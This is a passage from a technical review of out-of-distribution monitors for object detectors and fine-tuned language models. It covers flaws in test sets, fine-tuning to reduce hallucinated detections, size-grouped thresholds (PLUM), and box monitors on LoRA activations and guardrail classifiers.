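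To estimate how common this is, they ran a detector with over 500 classes on the 1,852 OpenImages images in the test. It found known objects in 104 of them, or 5.6%. These objects made up about 13% of all detections by the PASCAL-VOC and BDD100K detectors on the test images. Removing the faulty images lowered FPR95 by 9.85 percentage points for PASCAL-VOC and 5.58 for BDD100K.

One can check whether such large effects make sense. If a share p of the detections on OOD images are really known objects, and the filter accepts 95% of those and a share F of the real OOD detections, the test reports

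F + p(0.95 − F).

With p = 13% and F = 50%, it gives 55.9%, which is 5.9 points too high. This is close to the result for BDD100K. For PASCAL-VOC, the formula gives 9.85 points only if F is about 18%, much lower than for any filter in the table above. The researchers removed whole images, including everything else in them, so their figure can differ from the formula's, but an error of about 6 points seems a safer estimate than 10.

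*BAM*, the YOLO study and most other work on detectors used the same images, so their absolute scores are too pessimistic. Their rankings are probably more reliable, because the extra errors affect every filter that accepts known objects. The errors also shrink the gap between two filters, by a factor of 1 − p according to the formula.

### Unknown objects in the ID images

The opposite fault affects the threshold. To calculate FPR95, one sets the threshold so that the filter rejects at most 5% of the detections on ID images, counting all of these detections as known objects. But some of the images contain unlabelled camels or penguins, which the detector may report as a known class.

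Suppose there are 1,000 detections on ID images, 40 of them are really on unknown objects, and the filter is allowed to reject 50. If it correctly rejects all 40, it can reject only 10 of the 960 known objects. The threshold then has to be loose enough to accept 99% of the known objects instead of 95%, which also lets more unknown objects through on the OOD images.

Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD100K test images and 8.7% of the PASCAL-VOC test images contain at least one unknown object. Unknown objects make up 4.2% and 5.6% of all objects in the two sets, respectively. For PASCAL-VOC, a perfect filter could therefore use up its whole allowance on unknown objects, if the detector reported all of them. They didn't measure how much the unknown objects changed FPR95, because checking so many predictions by hand was impractical.

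They also tested the effect of removing *ID outliers*, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, which often got higher anomaly scores than real OOD objects. FPR95 on YOLO fell from 53.1% to 44.8% for BAM and from 53.8% to 44.7% for nearest neighbours. This correction is harder to justify than the other two, because a monitor that rejects a strange-looking bird has still raised a false alarm. The researchers also identified the outliers with a distance-based technique taken from the nearest-neighbour detector, so removing them was bound to help a filter that rejects objects far from their neighbours. The energy score, which works differently, improved by only 0.1 points.

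The later experiments use two new test sets of 1,000 images each. The near-OOD images show objects that resemble the known classes, and the far-OOD images show clearly different objects or none at all. A program searches each candidate image for the known classes, using a detector that accepts any class name as a prompt, and discards the image if it finds one. This should remove most of the hidden cars. It may also remove some of the hardest test cases, because an unfamiliar animal that the program mistakes for a horse is the kind of object that other detectors will get wrong.

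### Training the detector to ignore similar objects

A filter acts after the detector has made its mistake. Wu and colleagues instead tried to prevent the mistake, first in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* and then on more kinds of detector. They collected about 2,000 pictures of objects that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, and trained the detector further on these and its original data. Any detection on the new pictures counts as an error, so the detector learns to treat the objects as background. The loss is

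L = L(original data) + λ L(similar objects),

where λ sets how much the new pictures matter. The pictures came from a different dataset from the test images, and the two shared no categories.

The researchers call a detection on an OOD image a hallucination. The table shows the total number of hallucinations across their near-OOD and far-OOD images. The filter is a nearest-neighbour detector, and RT-DETR is a transformer-based object detector.

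| Detector and training data | Original | Filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO, BDD100K | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 |
| YOLO, PASCAL-VOC | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 | 1,797 | 963 |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 |
| RT-DETR, PASCAL-VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 | 1,930 | 856 |

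Fine-tuning alone left fewer hallucinations than the filter alone in every comparison, although the two were almost equal for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL-VOC. The filter removed 32% to 55% of the original detectors' hallucinations and 41% to 58% of those left after fine-tuning, so it catches some that fine-tuning misses.

Accuracy on known objects fell only slightly. For YOLO on BDD100K, mean average precision, the standard measure of a detector's accuracy, dropped from 0.263 to 0.256. Detection of small and partly hidden objects hardly worsened, though the detector was already poor at finding them.

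The combined YOLO results slightly overstate the reduction in hallucinations. They match the filter's published error rates only if the threshold was set after removing the ID outliers. With the outliers included, those rates imply 150 hallucinations on BDD100K instead of 127, and 264 on PASCAL-VOC instead of 194. The reductions would then be 89% and 81%, still large but below the reported 91% and 86%.

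More importantly, some of the improvement may come from lower confidence in general. The test counts a detection only if its confidence is at least 0.25, and fine-tuning lowered the average confidence on near-OOD images from 0.46 to 0.29. Raising the original detector's confidence threshold would also remove many hallucinations, though the detector would miss more objects. The paper doesn't compare fine-tuning with this much simpler change. The nearly constant accuracy suggests that fine-tuning does more than lower every confidence, as do images showing which regions the detector relies on. Before fine-tuning, YOLO often reported a bird because of green, leafy surroundings. Afterwards it relied more on the object itself.

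### Which similar objects to use

The choice of pictures involves a trade-off between reducing hallucinations and preserving accuracy. In the main experiments, a language model suggested the categories. The researchers also ranked categories by how similar their names were to the known classes, using a model that relates text to images. On BDD100K, the three closest categories for each class reduced near-OOD hallucinations from 770 to 143, and the three farthest reduced them to 226, but the closest lowered accuracy slightly more. When the researchers ranked categories by pictures instead of names, close and far categories gave almost the same results (233 and 239 hallucinations), so similarity may matter less than variety among the counterexamples.

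Fine-tuning can also reduce a specific type of error after deployment. Detectors trained on BDD100K often reported horses as pedestrians. Fine-tuning on 100 pictures of horses reduced these errors from over 1,000 to about 300 on a test set of about 900 pictures. In a separate test, 64 pictures removed more than 60% of the hallucinations on horses, and using more than 200 brought little further improvement. A box monitor can't easily use such pictures, because its boxes are built only from known objects. One way to use them would be to add a second set of boxes that encloses vectors of known mistakes, as in Wu, Falcone and Bensalem's 2021 monitor.

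A count of hallucinations doesn't show whether the system still registers that an object is present, which matters for a car. When a filter rejects a detection, the system still has the object's location, even though its class is unknown. When fine-tuning succeeds, the detector reports nothing there. If a detector misclassifies a horse on the road as a pedestrian, the car will probably still brake, but if it has learned to treat horses as background, the car needs another sensor to detect the horse at all. A detector with an extra class for unknown objects would therefore be better for driving than one that ignores them.

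### Boxes and nearest neighbours after fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues chose nearest neighbours as their filter because it usually did better than BAM on the fine-tuned detectors. The table gives FPR95 with all ID objects included:

| Detector and training data | BAM, near | Neighbours, near | BAM, far | Neighbours, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO, PASCAL-VOC | 48.8% | 56.8% | 62.6% | 60.3% |
| YOLO, BDD100K | 78.2% | 69.9% | 75.3% | 67.1% |
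| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-VOC | 63.0% | 59.1% | 47.0% | 42.5% |
| RT-DETR, PASCAL-VOC | 38.8% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 48.7% |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | 73.8% | 54.3% | 72.1% | 56.3% |

BAM did better in two of the ten comparisons, both on near-OOD images for PASCAL-VOC. On BDD100K it was clearly worse, by almost 20 points in one case. The table leaves out Faster R-CNN on BDD100K because the paper prints the same numbers for it as for RT-DETR. Those numbers fit RT-DETR's hallucination counts and not Faster R-CNN's, so the mistake is in the Faster R-CNN table. The results don't show whether filters work better on YOLO or on Faster R-CNN, because on PASCAL-VOC, BAM did better on YOLO for near-OOD images and on Faster R-CNN for far-OOD ones.

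The nearest-neighbour filter took only 4 MB, so the memory that boxes usually save matters little here. The filter processed about 3,400 predictions per second, or 0.3 milliseconds each. A driving scene with 20 predictions would take 6 milliseconds if the filter handled them one at a time, which is similar to BAM's 9 milliseconds.

Some errors remained after both fine-tuning and the filter. The detector reported a white tiger cub as a cat, an offshore drilling platform as a boat, and a sculpture of a bear in clothes as a person. In such cases, the features the network computes probably resemble those of the reported class. If so, a tighter box won't help, and the monitor needs to use different features.

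### Small objects, large objects and the image border

In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) point to another weakness of filters that use one threshold for all objects. The "box" in their title is the bounding box. Anomaly scores change with the size of the bounding box and with whether the image border cuts it off, even for ordinary objects. A single threshold therefore rejects too many known objects of some sizes and misses unknown objects of other sizes.

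Their example has equal numbers of small and large objects. Small ID objects have an average anomaly score of 10 and large ones have an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. OOD objects of either size score 2 higher on average. Among objects of the same size, AUROC is 0.92. But half of all OOD-ID pairs mix the two sizes, and in these the small object almost always has the higher score. The OOD object is the small one in half of the mixed pairs, so the overall AUROC is 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.71.

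The solution is to compare each detection only with known objects of similar size and border contact. Their method, called PLUM, uses four size levels and two kinds of border contact, which gives eight groups. If a group has n reference objects and j of them look at least as unusual as the new detection, the detection gets the rank

u = (1 + j) / (n + 1),

and the monitor rejects it if u is at most 5%. For example, if 3 of 199 reference objects look at least as unusual, u is 4/200, or 2%, and the monitor rejects the detection.

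This is the same counting argument that limited false alarms to 5% with 999 held-out images in the previous section, but here it holds for each group separately. The argument requires the reference objects to be comparable with new ones. PLUM takes them from the detector's own training images, so the guarantee isn't strict, but the measured rates were close. On BDD100K, a single threshold gave false alarm rates between 0% and 37% across groups, while PLUM's were between 2.6% and 5.8%.

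### Reading an earlier layer

PLUM also uses a different layer from BAM: the last stage of the *backbone*, the general image network that comes before the parts built for detection. It averages this layer's output inside the bounding box, divides the resulting vector by its length, and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Lee and colleagues argue that later layers serve only to find and tell apart the known classes, so they need not preserve the features that distinguish an unknown object. Cheng and colleagues suspected the same loss of information in the late layers of the Audi network.

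The effect of the layer was large. The table shows AUROC in percent for the same distance on Faster R-CNN, averaged over two sets of OOD images:

| Layer | PASCAL-VOC, one threshold | PASCAL-VOC, by group | BDD100K, one threshold | BDD100K, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last backbone stage | 74.2 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| fc1 | 54.7 | 60.2 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| fc2 | 58.5 | 65.0 | 87.8 | 86.6 |

On PASCAL-VOC, grouping alone raised the result for fc2 by 6.5 points and using the earlier layer alone raised it by 15.7, but doing both raised it by 34.5.

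BAM uses features from fc2, which looks like a poor choice of layer in this table. But the experiment tested only one kind of score, with one centre per class, and *BAM* argues that such scores don't fit fc2 features. Boxes might do better there. The good results on the backbone come from modelling each class as a round cluster, which *BAM* criticises, so choosing a better layer may matter more than choosing a more flexible shape.

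### Detector-level results in late 2026

Lee and colleagues compared PLUM with other methods on the standard test for Faster R-CNN. Each entry gives AUROC and then FPR95, both in percent:

| ID and OOD images | Nearest neighbours | VOS | SAFE | PLUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO | 84.7 / 60.3 | 89.6 / 46.4 | 78.6 / 51.1 | 91.5 / 44.2 |
| PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | 82.0 / 60.8 | 85.7 / 54.4 | 90.7 / 24.0 | 94.5 / 29.3 |
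| BDD100K, MS-COCO | 90.1 / 42.5 | 86.5 / 45.9 | 92.0 / 23.9 | 95.1 / 24.4 |
| BDD100K, OpenImages | 90.8 / 39.4 | 88.7 / 37.0 | 95.3 / 14.0 | 97.5 / 13.9 |

PLUM has the highest AUROC in all four tests, without retraining the detector. The comparison leaves out BAM and methods that use a large vision-language model at runtime. BAM was usually a little worse than nearest neighbours on the fine-tuned detectors, so it would probably be well behind PLUM here, but that is a guess because those results come from different networks and test images.

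The test still counts every detection on an OOD image as OOD, so the faults that Wu and colleagues found affect these scores too. The ID and OOD images also come from different collections with different styles, so a filter can do well by recognising the collection instead of the object. Lee and colleagues checked for this by placing bounding boxes on empty background, where a filter that uses only the objects should have an AUROC of 50%. SAFE, which trains a small network on backbone features, differed from that by up to 44 points. When they replaced its ID objects with objects of the same classes from MS-COCO photographs, its AUROC fell by 28 points, roughly to chance. PLUM changed by less than 1 point in that test. On background, it stayed within 6 points of 50% in three of the four comparisons but reached 73.5% in the fourth, PASCAL-VOC against OpenImages, so its score of 94.5% for that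 pair partly reflects differences between the photographs.

Whether a detection touches the image border can also help show which dataset it came from. With another detector, Deformable DETR, only 2.7% of the BDD100K detections touched the border, compared with about a third of those on OOD images, so border contact alone had an AUROC of about 65%. Comparing similar detections with each other removes this unearned advantage, and PLUM's grouping did lower the AUROC for that detector on BDD100K, from 95.8% to 94.4%.

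A designer could apply both of PLUM's changes to boxes. The ranking works with any score, including the factor by which a box has to grow to contain a vector, and a monitor could fit its boxes to the backbone's output. The monitor would still make errors on objects whose features are close to those of a known class. PLUM correctly rejected a giraffe that the detector had called a horse with a confidence of 0.96, but it accepted a zebra that looked like a horse.

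## Can box monitors filter the questions put to a fine-tuned language model?

At least one published monitor uses boxes to keep a language model on its subject. It is meant for models that a company has *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on one field such as medicine. A common fine-tuning method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds pairs of small matrices beside some of the model's large weight matrices and trains only the added ones.

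A fine-tuned model still answers questions outside its subject, often badly. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, examined how two medical models answered off-subject questions. The one tuned for mental health related most of its answers back to mental health, and the one tuned for eye medicine mostly made things up. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) tries to filter out off-subject questions by applying box abstraction monitors, used earlier on object detectors, to the LoRA matrices.

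### Boxes without classes

The method has four steps:

1. The fine-tuned model processes its own training questions, and the monitor records a feature vector for each from the LoRA layer.
2. K-means divides the vectors into clusters.
3. The monitor fits the tightest box to each cluster and widens every side by a margin.
4. At runtime, the monitor flags a new question as OOD if its vector lies outside all the boxes.

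LoRA changes a layer's output from W₀x to W₀x + BAx, where W₀ is the original weight matrix. The matrix A reduces x to a few numbers, and B expands them again. In *Beyond fine-tuning* (2024), Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues had already used the short vector Ax to detect OOD questions. In the model they used, Llama2-7B, x has 4,096 numbers and Ax has 16. They attached LoRA at two places in each of 32 layers, so each token (a word or part of a word) gives 2 × 32 × 16 = 1,024 numbers, a product the paper misprints as 2,048. They then averaged these numbers over all the tokens in the question.

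The model already computes Ax, so obtaining the vector takes almost no extra computation. However, companies usually merge BA into W₀ before deployment to make the model faster. The merged model no longer computes Ax, so the monitor requires the unmerged version.

The earlier monitors use the predicted class to decide which boxes to check. A language model that writes text predicts no class, so clusters replace classes, and a question passes if its vector falls in any box. This lets the monitor check a question before the model writes an answer. But the monitor can no longer detect when a vector resembles one kind of training input while the model's output belongs to another.

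### Margins in standard deviations

If a cluster's values for coordinate j run from lⱼ to uⱼ and have the standard deviation σⱼ, the widened interval is

[lⱼ − Δσⱼ, uⱼ + Δσⱼ].

Δ is the same for every coordinate, but σⱼ varies, so the margin Δσⱼ does too. For example, suppose a cluster contains eight questions, each with two coordinates. On the first coordinate, four questions have the value 0.2 and four have 0.6, so σ₁ = 0.2. On the second, one question has 0.2, six have 0.4 and one has 0.6, so σ₂ = 0.1. The tight box is [0.2, 0.6] × [0.2, 0.6]. With Δ = 0.5, the margins are 0.1 and 0.05, and the box becomes [0.1, 0.7] × [0.15, 0.65].

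The widened box contains the vector (0.68, 0.5) but not (0.5, 0.68). A box enlarged by a uniform factor would contain both or neither, because both intervals have the same width. The second coordinate gets a smaller margin because only two unusual questions set its range. Like a percentage margin, this margin does not widen the box of a cluster with only one question.

*LoRA-BAM* chooses Δ so that 95% of held-out ID questions pass. A designer can find this value by first computing, for each held-out question, the smallest Δ at which some box contains it. In the example, (0.68, 0.5) needs a Δ of 0.08/0.2 = 0.4 and (0.5, 0.68) needs 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. With 200 held-out questions, the designer then sets Δ to the 190th-smallest of these values.

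A box monitor needs a margin when the vectors are long. A new value falls outside the range of 100 others about 2% of the time, so an ordinary question represented by 1,024 numbers would fall outside about 20 intervals of a tight box around 100 similar questions. The margin has to be wide enough to cover the largest of these violations, which can make the box very loose.

A box checks each number separately, so it can miss many small shifts that Mahalanobis distance would detect. Suppose the 1,024 numbers vary independently in one round cluster, and both detectors reject 5% of ordinary questions. The sides of the box then lie about 4.1 standard deviations from its centre. If OOD questions shift every number by half a standard deviation, the box rejects only about 18% of them, while Mahalanobis distance rejects nearly all. If they shift a single number by ten standard deviations, the box rejects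 nearly all of them and Mahalanobis distance about two-thirds. Questions from a neighbouring subject seem more likely to cause many small shifts than one large one, which would favour Mahalanobis distance, but in real vectors the numbers are not independent and the clusters are not round.

### Keeping paraphrases together

A monitor should give the same result for "What causes gout?" and "Why do people get gout?" If the vectors for these two questions are far apart, a tight box around the first vector may exclude the second. *LoRA-BAM* therefore adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that encourages the vectors of paraphrased questions to stay close.

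Later results suggest that the problem is serious. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, one of whom also worked on LoRA-BAM, tested several scores on the hidden values of language models that they had not fine-tuned. The ID questions were bank customers' requests of 38 kinds. They set each threshold to reject about 5% of ordinary ID questions, then tried 500 paraphrases of supported requests and a set of requests of 39 unsupported kinds:

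| Score | Paraphrases rejected | Unsupported requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 18% |
| Distance from the main directions of the data | 89% | 12% |
| Nearest neighbours | 73% | 9% |
| Linear classifier trained with some OOD examples | 13% | 4% |

All four scores rejected more of the legitimate paraphrases than of the requests they were supposed to stop. None of them uses boxes, but a box monitor's decision also depends on how far a question lies from the training vectors, so it could easily fail in the same way. However, one language model wrote all 500 paraphrases, and its style may have made them look more unusual than real customers' rewordings.

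Accepting 95% of held-out exam questions therefore doesn't guarantee a 5% false alarm rate for real users, who phrase their questions differently.

The earlier box monitors left the network unchanged, but the paraphrase term changes how the model is trained, so a company with an already tuned model would have to tune it again. The term could also make all the vectors nearly identical. Every paraphrase would then be close to its original, but OOD questions would be close to in-distribution ones too. The rest of the fine-tuning loss works against this, since the model still has to give different answers to different questions.

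*LoRA-BAM* reports results with and without the term, but at different false alarm rates. It includes no boxes calibrated to 95% for the model trained without the term. The nearest setting, Δ = 1, rejects 9% of ID questions instead of 5%, so the comparison can't isolate the term's effect.

### Tests on medical questions

*LoRA-BAM* takes its test protocol and its Mahalanobis baseline from Salimbeni and colleagues. They fine-tuned their model on MedMCQA, about 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The OOD questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. Medicine and biology were near-OOD, while subjects such as law and computer science were far-OOD. Their AUROCs show how hard the task is for detectors without boxes:

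| Features and score | Clinical knowledge | Anatomy | College biology | Computer science | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.651 | 0.383 | 0.654 | 0.587 | 0.712 |
| Last layer, Mahalanobis | 0.428 | 0.312 | 0.774 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| LoRA, Mahalanobis | 0.814 | 0.733 | 0.890 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| LoRA, nearest neighbours | 0.819 | 0.729 | 0.890 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the words of the text. Far-OOD questions are almost trivial for the other three detectors, so boxes could show an advantage only on near-OOD questions. On those, the LoRA vectors did much better than the last layer. This may be partly because the LoRA vectors cover all 32 layers, while the comparison vector covers only the last.

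The near-OOD test has a more basic problem. MedMCQA covers 21 medical subjects, and Gupta and colleagues list anatomy as one of them, so an anatomy question from MMLU is OOD only because it comes from a different exam. If a medical assistant refused to answer it, the user would see a false alarm. A high detection rate on these questions could mean that the monitor has learned to recognise the style of the Indian entrance exams in MedMCQA.

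The stated purpose of *LoRA-BAM* is to filter out questions "beyond the model's competence", which is different from detecting a change of subject. Salimbeni and colleagues tested whether the Mahalanobis distance of the LoRA vector could separate wrong answers from right ones. Its AUROC was 0.531 on the medical questions, 0.523 on near-OOD questions and 0.509 on far-OOD ones, barely better than guessing. The model's uncertainty about its answer did slightly better, and the best combination reached only 0.589. Boxes built on similar vectors may detect a change of subject, but there is little reason to expect them to detect a wrong answer.

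### The axes of a LoRA vector are arbitrary

A monitor's boxes depend on the choice of axes. In a ReLU layer, each axis is a neuron with its own on/off threshold, and rotating the axes would change what the network computes. LoRA has no such function between A and B. For any invertible matrix R, replacing A with RA and B with BR⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged:

(BR⁻¹)(RA) = BA.

The two versions of the model give the same answers to every question, but their vectors Ax differ, and so do the boxes. A cluster that lies along an axis in one version may lie along a diagonal in the other, where its box is mostly empty. Training normally starts A from random numbers, so which version the designer gets depends partly on chance.

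Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem because it gives the same result after any invertible change of axes. A designer who wants boxes could first rotate the vectors to their principal components. Computation time is no reason to avoid either method. Li and colleagues measured 9.6 milliseconds for the model alone and 10.0 with a Mahalanobis check, so a faster box check would save very little time.

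### Boxes around harmful prompts

The clearest later use of boxes on a language model's activations is by Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), though their aim in *Beyond Red-Teaming* was to study guardrail classifiers, which detect harmful prompts. They took the last hidden vector of each of 9,900 toxic prompts, rotated the vectors to their main directions and fitted a box with no margin. Of 100 held-out toxic prompts, 83% fell inside the box for a classifier built on GPT-2, but only 23% did for one built on Llama-3.1-8B. Splitting the prompts into clusters raised the Llama figure to at most 28% and let in more benign prompts.

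Kezins and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads harmful content over a wide region, but the length of the vectors explains much of the difference between the models without this assumption. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per vector and the smallest GPT-2 has 768. Each number in a new vector has a 2/9,901 probability of lying outside the range of 9,900 earlier values. If the numbers were independent, the box would exclude 56% of new toxic prompts for Llama and 14% for GPT-2. The measured shares were 77% and 17%. The rotation may account for some of the remainder, because it was fitted to the same prompts as the box.

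Calibrating the margins as in LoRA-BAM would, by construction, raise the share of toxic prompts inside the boxes to about 95%. It is unknown how many benign prompts the wider boxes would also contain.

The researchers also tried to prove that each classifier flags everything in its box, much as the Audi team had proved properties of a steering network. All the proofs failed. The single-box proofs were bound to fail, because some of the toxic prompts inside those boxes had classifier scores as low as 0.002.

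### Other ways to limit a model to its subject

Other researchers use different shapes or none. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a learned polytope in feature space, whose flat sides can face any direction. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) uses cones and cylinders instead. Both papers are about safe and unsafe content, and don't test whether a question belongs to the subject a model was fine-tuned on.

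Gupta and colleagues switch off a layer's most active neurons, a few at a time, until the model's answer changes. They expect answers to in-distribution questions to change only after more neurons are off. This method detected out-of-distribution questions better than the simpler variants they compared it with. However, it requires the model to answer each question many times and a second model to compare the answers, whereas a box check needs only one pass over the question.

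Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, use only in-distribution text to learn which internal features usually follow one another from layer to layer. Their method struggled on a dataset with 150 narrowly defined kinds of request, especially with the smaller of two models. They think many of the requests activated the same features. If so, the requests' vectors would also overlap, and smaller boxes wouldn't separate them.

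Their main baseline may be the most useful comparison for LoRA-BAM. It classifies a text as ID if the text is much more probable under the fine-tuned model than under the original one. With unmerged LoRA matrices, a designer already has both models, because switching the matrices off restores the original. The test requires a second pass over the question, but it needs no clusters or boxes, and its result doesn't depend on the arbitrary axes of the LoRA vector.
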